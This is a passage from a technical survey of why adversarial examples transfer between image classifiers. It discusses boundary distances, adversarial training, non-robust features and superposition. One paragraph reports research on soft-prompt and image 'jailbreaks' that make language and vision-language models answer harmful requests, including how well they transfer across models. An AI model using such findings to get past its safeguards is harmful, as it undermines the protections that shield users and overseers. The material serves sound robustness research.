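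*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the count to the ℓ∞ norm and to ImageNet, where an ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the images tested. These are still a tiny fraction of the directions available. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a small set of directions from a network's structure at a given input. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along these directions cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

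### The gap between two boundaries

Let v be a direction of length 1. The distance from an image x to model f's boundary along v is the smallest t > 0 for which f gives x + tv a different label from x. Writing this distance as D(f), the gap between the boundaries of models f and h along v is

|D(f) − D(h)|

For the three-pixel classifiers, the shortest perturbation that reaches classifier A's boundary has length 0.067 and points along v = (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3). In that direction, classifier B's day score starts at 0.3, falls by 5.67 per unit of distance and reaches zero after 0.053. B's boundary is nearer than A's by a gap of 0.014, so any perturbation along v that fools A also fools B. Classifier C's score rises along v, so no perturbation in that direction reaches C's boundary.

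If the victim's boundary is farther from the input than the surrogate's, the attacker has to push the input far enough past the surrogate's boundary to cover the gap, as Szegedy and colleagues did by enlarging their perturbations.

Tramèr and colleagues measured distances and gaps for logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a neural network, on digits and on malware. They used three kinds of direction:

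- an adversarial direction, computed from one of the models
- the direction of the nearest test example from another class
- the direction of a random input that the model puts in another class

For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the example to the boundary in all three kinds of direction. For instance, the logistic model's boundary was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The exception was the support vector machine, which had much larger gaps in adversarial directions when used as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their version trained a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from the rest, which changes the problem the attack has to solve.

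Liu and colleagues found nearby decision boundaries on ImageNet even though their five networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other. They drew each network's boundary on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction, and the boundaries lined up closely. When they moved the image along VGG-16's gradient, the first new label from all three ResNets was "orange".

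VGG-16 also had a small hole inside the region it labelled correctly, and none of the other networks had one there. A perturbation that ends in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why some very small perturbations fail to transfer. This result comes from one plane through one photograph, so it is weak evidence of how common these holes are.

### Whether adversarial training moves the boundary

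Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had left a digit network's decision boundary roughly where it was and mainly made the network's gradient less useful to an attacker. They used an ordinary network as the surrogate and the adversarially trained one as the victim. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between the two models' boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, so a perturbation of about 2.27, within the budget of 5, would typically reach the victim's boundary too.

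That conclusion depends on allowing large perturbations. A perturbation of length 5 is longer than the distance of about 4 that an image must move toward a real digit of another class before the logistic model changes its label. With a limit of 2, the average perturbation would still cross a boundary at a distance of 1.96 (1.64 plus the original gap) but not one at 2.27.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows how training can make a network's gradient less useful to an attacker without making the network much more robust. An Inception v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples misclassified 22.0% of clean ImageNet images. At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, a single-step attack computed from the network itself raised the error only to 26.6%, but the same attack computed from an ordinary Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the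 network's own gradient, the error rose to 64.8%. The loss surface had become sharply curved very close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to which direction would raise the loss.

This also distorts the count of adversarial directions. On this network, at the larger budgets, the method found no adversarial directions for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the rest. The method searches around the gradient, so it may have found none because the gradient is uninformative rather than because the boundary is far away.

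Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards instead of directly from correct labels, have a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), these classifiers resisted direct gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but adversarial examples computed from conventionally trained networks cut one classifier's accuracy to 8.29%. Examples computed from the reinforcement-trained networks transferred much less well, and every network attacked with them stayed above 40% accuracy.

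Adversarial training with multi-step attacks does move the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse patterns and fine detail (low and high spatial frequencies). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adversarial training increased the distance most for fine detail. Before adversarial training, the distance in those directions was already much larger than the training perturbations, so small changes to the training images can move a boundary they are too small to reach.

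Transfer results fit this explanation. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained models kept 48.09% accuracy against examples computed from ordinary networks at a perturbation budget of 16. Examples computed from other adversarially trained networks fooled them far more often, which we would expect if adversarial training moved different networks' decision boundaries in similar ways.

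### Does closeness explain transfer or restate it?

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that transfer depends solely on the two models' decision boundaries, and gives a short proof. An adversarial example fools the surrogate, so it lies across one of the surrogate's boundaries from the clean image. It transfers exactly when it also lies across one of the victim's boundaries.

The argument is correct, but almost by definition. A decision boundary is where a model changes its label, so saying that an example transfers because the victim's boundary is nearby adds little to saying that the victim changes its label nearby. The same objection applies to the gap between boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues measured in adversarial directions.

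The other measurements use directions towards real digits or random inputs, which no attack chose, so transfer alone would not imply that the boundaries are close there as well. The size of the gap also gives a testable prediction that examples stopping just past the surrogate's boundary should transfer poorly.

The experiments in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* support this. They used an attack that stays close to the surrogate's boundary and tested its examples on 100 victims that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting parameters. On average, an untargeted example fooled 8% of the victims on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. Using a second CIFAR-10 surrogate with different starting parameters gave the same outcome in 80% of cases, but mostly because many examples fooled no victim. Excluding those examples, agreement was 27%. The exact position of a boundary therefore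 depends a good deal on chance, even when the data and design are the same.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* raises a different objection, that transfer between two models can depend on which one the examples are built against. Examples built against DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while examples built against the VGG-13 with the same attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. This counts against explaining transfer by a single score for how similar two models' boundaries are, because that score would be the same whichever model was the surrogate. The objection doesn't apply to the gap as Tramèr and colleagues define it, because they measure it along a direction computed from the surrogate, so swapping the models changes both the direction and the gap.

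The measurements don't explain why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training data have a strong influence. Ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks had nearby boundaries for coarse, low-frequency patterns and distant ones for fine, high-frequency detail. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained networks on the altered images. The nearby boundaries largely moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern did not exactly mirror the original. If the network's design alone had fixed the boundaries, the nearby ones would have stayed at the low frequencies.

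### Accurate models with separate weaknesses

Transfer is so common that one might expect adversarial examples to transfer between any two models that have low error on the same task and are both vulnerable to such examples. Tramèr and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis. If it were true, no accurate model could resist transferred attacks without also resisting direct ones.

They found conditions under which a form of the hypothesis holds for simple models, using a perturbation along the difference between the two classes' average images. They then built a case in which it fails, using a linear model and a quadratic one, whose score can also use products of two pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both models were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with perturbations of ℓ2 length 4 transferred between them at a rate above 60%.

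Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative pixel values. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is an XOR pattern, named after the logical operation that tests whether two inputs differ. Neither pixel indicates the class by itself, so the pattern doesn't help a linear model, which adds up separate contributions from each pixel. The quadratic model can classify perfectly using only the product of the two pixels, which is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7.

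Both models were still vulnerable after retraining, but to different perturbations. The standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, while reversing the sign relation between the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, and fooling both models required adding the two together.

The counterexample shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, because Tramèr and colleagues designed the pattern so that only one of the models could use it. They left open whether any real dataset has this property.

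They also describe a simpler thought experiment in which two models learn the same task from separate halves of the input features, such as the left and right halves of an image. The first model ignores the right half, so a perturbation computed to mislead it changes only the left half. That perturbation doesn't transfer to the second model, which uses only the right half, however vulnerable each model is. An attacker could probably still fool both models by computing examples from a third model that uses the whole image, because those examples would alter both halves.

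Developers can try to get some of this separation without hiding any pixels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trains several networks that make decisions together and penalizes alignment between their input gradients, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all.

Attacks can also fail to transfer between networks of the same kind. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies small networks that have to represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The features overlap, so an attack can use some of them to disturb others. When correlations ran through all the features in the data, different networks arranged them similarly and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when only pairs of features were correlated, and 5% when the features were uncorrelated and each network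 arranged them in its own way.

### Perturbing the input and perturbing a representation

All of these attacks change the input, which the surrogate and victim share. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared them with attacks that change a model's representation, the list of numbers that an internal layer computes from the input. They argue that input attacks can transfer, but that representation attacks transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

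The proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes a representation φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), where w holds the final layer's weights. The second rotates the representation and adjusts its final weights to compensate. Any input perturbation therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds the same δ to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the inverse of the second network's rotation.

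If w = (3, 4) and δ = (0.06, 0.08), then δ raises the first network's output by 0.5. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (−0.08, 0.06) and the second network's output does not change. For a random rotation in H dimensions, δ is equally likely to raise or lower the second network's output, and the average size of the change is about √(2/(πH)) of the change in the first, or about 3.5% when H = 512.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They optimised a single perturbation to push 20 images of one class into a target class, either in the pixels or at an internal layer. The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimisation. The internal perturbations fooled the networks they were optimised against but rarely any others, with some exceptions at the first layer. Neither larger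 budgets nor optimising against up to seven networks at once helped the internal perturbations transfer.

Language models gave a similar result. The attack was a soft prompt, a sequence of numerical vectors placed before those representing the text. Soft prompts optimised to make one model answer harmful requests mostly failed on independently developed models, but often worked across 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had produced by further training. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

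CKA, the similarity measure that Cox and Bunzel propose for choosing surrogates, separated the two groups less clearly, because some independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, so the two networks in the proof would be identical by this measure. That suits input attacks, which a rotation does not affect, but is misleading for attacks on representations.

The proof guarantees that input attacks transfer by assuming that the two networks agree on every input, including perturbed ones. Real models agree mainly on ordinary inputs. The linear and quadratic models in the XOR experiment could both classify clean digits accurately, yet they disagreed on each other's adversarial examples. A shared input space makes transfer possible, but the models must also respond to the same changes in their inputs.

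Gupta and colleagues use their distinction to explain why earlier studies could not transfer image "jailbreaks", images optimised to make a vision-language model break its rules. In the models they studied, an adapter converts the image into vectors for the language model, and different models' adapters produce dissimilar vectors. An image attack therefore behaves like an attack on a representation. Text attacks optimised on two of these models did transfer to others, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the target model. Perturbations optimised directly on the adapter's output also transferred. The explanation cannot cover every image attack, because those in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* did transfer to commercial assistants.

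## Explaining transfer by features learned from the same data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, explains in four steps how the training data could give separately trained models the same weaknesses:

1. Ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Standard training aims only at accuracy, so a model uses any pattern that helps, including these.
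3. Models trained on separate samples from the same source tend to learn similar patterns.
4. A perturbation that fools one model by reversing such patterns will therefore fool other models that use them.

This would explain why Tramèr and colleagues found that two networks share many adversarial directions. Those directions would correspond to patterns that both networks use.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

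The formal definitions cover two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data, and δ for a perturbation within the budget.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that its sign tends to match the label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all allowed δ. It still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every input.
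- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that test even for γ = 0. The worst perturbations then make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose an image has two independent measurements. They average 2 and 0.1 in one class and −2 and −0.1 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05 within each class. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.89. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.2 can lower the first measurement's usefulness to 0.80 or the second's to −0.89, so the first is robust and the second is not. If the perturbation were limited to 0.05, the second would be robust too.

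If both measurements follow a normal distribution, a classifier that uses only the first is right 97.7% of the time, and a perturbation of 2 is needed to move an average image across its decision boundary. The most accurate classifier uses both measurements and is right 99.8% of the time, but a perturbation of 0.2, a tenth as large, is enough to fool it.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case. They show that adversarial training leaves the estimated class averages unchanged but makes the model overestimate the noise in the tightly clustered measurements, so it relies on them less.

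### The relabelling experiment

Their central experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. It has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image towards that class with 100 steps of PGD against the ResNet-50. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
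4. Replace the image's original label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture labelled "dog" may plainly show a deer. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

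| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% unless the test set was balanced.

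With random targets, the original content of an image does not predict its new label, so the network has to learn from what the perturbation added. But the perturbation may also shift robust features slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can move by 0.1. Random relabelling reduces the feature's average agreement with the label to 0, and the attack then raises it to 0.1, which a network can learn from.

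The fixed targets control for this leakage. Each class always gets the label of the next class in the list, so every deer is labeled "dog". In a two-class version of the example, swapping the labels would make the agreement −1, and the attack would raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned the robust features would classify clean deer as dogs, so the trained network's 43.7% accuracy has to come from something else.

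In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the randomly relabelled set, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the set with fixed targets. The 23.5% is a lower bound on leakage, since a nonlinear model might extract more. Goh compares it with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet. The leakage is more serious when compared with the CIFAR-10 result of 63.3%.

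Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network trained with fixed targets gave the shifted label for a clean image, such as "dog" for a deer. It did so 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, whose predictions hardly change under such small perturbations. A network trained on the resulting images matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, because without non-robust patterns for the target class it learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels.

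### Is the new network copying the old one?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs (passes through the data), to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, unperturbed and with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The errors carry information because they are not random. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network can learn the same association.

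Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had proposed this kind of distillation, because the second network could not become accurate by copying features that do not predict the labels of ordinary images. The fixed-target version is also harder to explain by informative labels, because a rule sets those labels without using the first network. Any information about that network must therefore come through the perturbations.

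Another of their experiments changed a network's robustness by changing only its training images. For each image, they altered an unrelated one until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. They then labelled the altered image with the first image's class. In principle, only features that the adversarially trained network uses still predict the label in the resulting training set.

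Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% on clean images and 4.5% under attack. When the researchers built the set from an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. So vulnerability depends partly on the training data, even when the training method is the same. But the first set came from an adversarially trained network, and adversarial training itself gave much higher accuracy under attack, 82.5%.

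### From shared features to transfer

The relabelling experiment supports the first two steps of the argument. To test the link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images computed from the ResNet-50, and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the fixed-target images, and the same held for targeted transfer.

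The feature account predicts this pattern, because an architecture that easily learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features should also be easy to fool by reversing them. It would also explain why separately trained networks have partly aligned gradients. However, five architectures is a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same pattern. A network that processes images much as ResNet-50 does might both learn well from its perturbations and be fooled by them, whatever the perturbations contain.

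### Nakkiran's adversarial examples

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and hardly any other. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct class, and the fᵢ are ten other ResNet-18s. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct answer. Nakkiran tested the examples on newly trained networks outside the ten, then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. In the table, transfer means that a new network gives the target class, and the last two columns describe a network trained on the relabelled examples.

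| Attack | Fools f | Transfers | Matches true labels | Matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples hardly transferred, and a network trained on them scored below chance on the true labels because it had learned to label deer as dogs. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features of the data, but that a network also has many "bugs", or errors specific to that network.

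The PGD rows also weaken one of the earlier findings. Under ℓ∞, the network trained on ordinary PGD examples matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used different networks and larger budgets (2.5 under ℓ2, compared with 0.5), so the figures are not directly comparable. But networks evidently don't always rely more on non-robust features when these conflict with robust ones.

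Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which vulnerability comes from overfitting. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixels running from −1 to +1, a linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 then fooled it on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network. The data had no fragile pattern to learn, and the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

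Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said their claim was that useful non-robust features exist, so removing a model's bugs will not remove its vulnerability. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also took Nakkiran's examples as further evidence about transfer. When they added the new dataset to their plot of learning against transfer, it fell on the trend line, with little learning and little transfer.

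That extra point is less independent than it looks, because the second term in Nakkiran's formula may do more than remove features of the target class. It also favours perturbations that make the other networks more confident in the original class, which would add that class's non-robust features to images labelled as something else. A network trained on such images would be even more likely to learn the shifted labels. The result shows that a perturbation can fool a network without reversing the features it shares with others, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary perturbation is feature and how much is bug.

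### Is the definition too broad?

Nakkiran objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every data distribution has such features. We can construct one from any robust feature by adding a term that is zero on ordinary images but large and misleading just outside them. The sum predicts the label as well as the original feature on ordinary images but fails under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though it contains no new information about the data.

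Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such combinations, as Goh had also pointed out, but answered that the relabelling experiment rules them out as the explanation. A perturbation would reverse only the added term, which is useless on clean images, and the robust part would still indicate the original class. A network trained with fixed targets would then learn to connect the robust part to the wrong label and fail the clean test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some of the reversible patterns are predictive on their own, which is narrower than what the definition expresses.

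How predictive non-robust features are also depends on what the network is learning to do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) trained networks on non-robust features with three self-supervised methods, which learn from the structure of images without labels. The resulting networks were hardly usable, while those trained on robust features did nearly as well as those trained on natural images. Adversarial examples computed against a network trained one way also rarely transferred to networks trained another way. The third step of the argument therefore requires models to share a kind of training as well as a source of data. Even that may not be enough, because the linear and quadratic classifiers in the previous section's XOR experiment used different patterns in the same images.

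The feature account therefore best explains adversarial examples that standard attacks compute and that transfer between networks trained on labelled images. It does not explain Nakkiran's examples or vulnerability caused by overfitting. Many ordinary perturbations probably combine features with bugs, since a gradient step changes the input in whatever direction raises the loss.

### Artefacts or parts of meaningful patterns?

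A non-robust feature could be a meaningless quirk of the dataset, or a small part of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, describe the second kind as entangled with robust features. They trained networks on images relabelled so that mainly non-robust features were useful for predicting the label, then tested them on images built to preserve only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If non-robust features were just quirks of the dataset, they should not help the networks classify these test images.

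On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of these images correctly. Networks trained with fixed targets got 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues argue that even this is meaningful, because the misleading robust features should have pushed accuracy below chance. On a reduced version of Restricted ImageNet, networks trained with fixed targets got 22% to 24%, though the dataset's unequal groups again make the baseline uncertain. The test also depends on the images containing no trace of other useful features. These results suggest an amendment to the feature account, that some non-robust features belong to patterns people would recognise, but they don't show how many do.

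The same study found that slightly robust networks learn features that other networks share more widely. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features. It classified 79.9% correctly when the images were rebuilt from the features of a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when the budget was 1. Adversarial examples computed from these networks showed the rise and fall in transfer described earlier, and the gain was much larger for targeted examples than for untargeted ones.

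### Adversarially trained surrogates

If transfer depended only on fragile features, adversarial training should make a network a worse surrogate, because it discourages the use of those features. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) found that adversarial training made networks better surrogates on ImageNet. The researchers collected 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight large ones, using both versions of each, for a total of eight surrogates and sixteen victims.

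They perturbed 2,000 images against each surrogate, with a maximum perturbation of 16 on the 0–255 scale. At each step, the attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input, adds the average to a running total, and uses that total to update the image. The table shows the victim models' average accuracy, so lower figures mean more transfer.

| Examples computed from | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
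|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |

The adversarially trained surrogates were more effective than ordinary ones against both kinds of victim, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained victims and 6 against ordinary ones. The paper concludes that robust networks are especially good at attacking each other. However, examples from robust surrogates lowered both groups' accuracy by about 51 percentage points from its clean level, which qualifies this conclusion a little. Robust victims kept about a fifth of their clean accuracy, and ordinary victims kept about a third.

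The exceptions are mostly pairs of related, ordinarily trained networks. Examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for examples from the adversarially trained version. Examples from the ordinary network were also more effective within the EfficientNet family and between two vision transformers. Networks with similar designs may share fine-grained features that less similar networks lack.

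To explain the overall result, the researchers mapped which pixels contributed most to each network's answer. For an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different networks are more likely to share the kind of features the robust network used. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, similarly report that targeted attacks transfer better when perturbations carry more complete features of the target class. But a few maps cannot show that these features cause the transfer. Mildly robust networks also have smoother losses, as discussed earlier, which could also explain why they make better surrogates.

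The result supports the view that shared features matter for transfer, but contradicts the idea that these features must be the most fragile ones. It is consistent with the formal definition, under which robustness depends on the perturbation budget. The surrogates were trained against perturbations of 2 on the 0–255 scale, while the attack used 16. A feature can be robust at 2 and still be non-robust at 16, like the small measurement in the earlier example.

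### Features that share directions inside a network

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how a network stores features. A feature here is a concept, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in the space of an internal layer's outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others.

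Few features are active at once on ordinary images, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up by activating many overlapping features together. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating each of those by 0.2 raises the target's activation by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything to the image that resembles the target.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the small networks from the previous section, where attacks transferred between networks when correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features alike. The networks had to find which class had the most evidence in the input, so the correct answer after any perturbation was known exactly. The overlaps between features predict the best perturbation, and the perturbations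 PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When the internal layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

In vision transformers, how well overlaps between class directions predict an attack's effects depends on how far the network is compressed. Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects of each CIFAR-10 attack on the classes that were neither source nor target. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer before the class scores had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Accuracy on clean images was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. Attacks on the ten-dimensional network still succeeded, so such overlap is not necessary for an attack to work. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

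Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, so the features overlap. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Robustness therefore depends on more than the amount of overlap, and probably also on how the overlapping features are arranged.

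In real networks, researchers have only been able to test whether changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody has a way to set the level of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet ResNet-18s trained to different levels of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training could also simplify a network's activity in other ways. In the last stage of a network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these learned features as clean images did, as the interference account predicts.

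The superposition account partly conflicts with the feature account. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is non-robust because of the data and the attacker's budget, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Attacks succeeded on their small networks even though every input value was genuine evidence for its class. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result but interpret it differently. They think a network can learn from the perturbations because these contain interfering combinations of useful features.

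Both accounts give the data a role in transfer. Across four image datasets, Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random seeds had similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 or higher, and that similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, lay close together. The accounts differ in how much the data alone could reveal about the weakness. If fragile patterns in the images cause it, dataset statistics should reveal at least some of those patterns, which is the idea behind statistical adversaries. If overlap causes it, the statistics would also have to predict how a network packs its features together.

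## Perturbations computed from a dataset without attacking a model

The simplest statistics an attacker can compute from a dataset are the averages of each class, and turning them into a perturbation doesn't require a model's gradients.

### Nine hundred weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes artificial data for which perturbations can be computed without attacking a model. One such dataset has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and 900 features. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature's mean is +0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second, so its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 features has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero.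 The best linear rule uses the sign of this average and is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who knows the class means can move every feature of an input by 0.2 towards the other class. The average then centres on the other class's mean, so the rule is almost always wrong. The table shows the rule's accuracy after this and other shifts.

| Change to every feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
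| 0.1 towards the other class | 50% |
| 0.2 towards the other class | 0.1% |
| 0.2 up or down at random | 99.8% |
| 0.2 in a direction estimated from 100 examples of each class | 2% |

Random shifts mostly cancel out, so they move the average by only about 0.007. In the last row, the attacker has to estimate the means from a sample, and the estimates give the right direction for about 92% of the features, which is enough.

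The shift of 0.2 has an ℓ2 length of 6, which is small compared with the typical distance of about 42 between two inputs from the same class. In the terms of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, each of the 900 features is useful but non-robust at this budget.

Non-linear classifiers cannot escape either if they are accurate enough. Tsipras and colleagues' full version of the data has one more feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The attacker leaves this strong feature alone. Even so, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy under the attack, for the following reason:

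1. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features follow the distribution of the right one.
2. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of those inputs wrong. On the rest, it sides with the weak features.
3. In the other 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right. After the shift, these inputs have exactly the same distribution as clean inputs from the other class with a misleading strong feature.
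4. The classifier therefore sides with the weak features on at least four-fifths of these too, which is now a mistake. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19%.

(A classifier that reaches this limit has used up its whole 1% of error in step 2, so it gets none of the remaining attacked inputs right.)

The proof uses no model's parameters or gradients. Tsipras and colleagues note that the same perturbations would fool classifiers trained on independent samples of these data, and suggest that this may hint at why adversarial examples transfer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature avoids the problem and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The weakness therefore comes from the data together with the requirement that accuracy exceed 95%.

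### Moving an input along the difference between class means

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried this kind of shift on real data in 2017, under the name "model-agnostic" perturbation. They define δ as half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes and perturb an input with label y by

r = −ε·y·δ/‖δ‖

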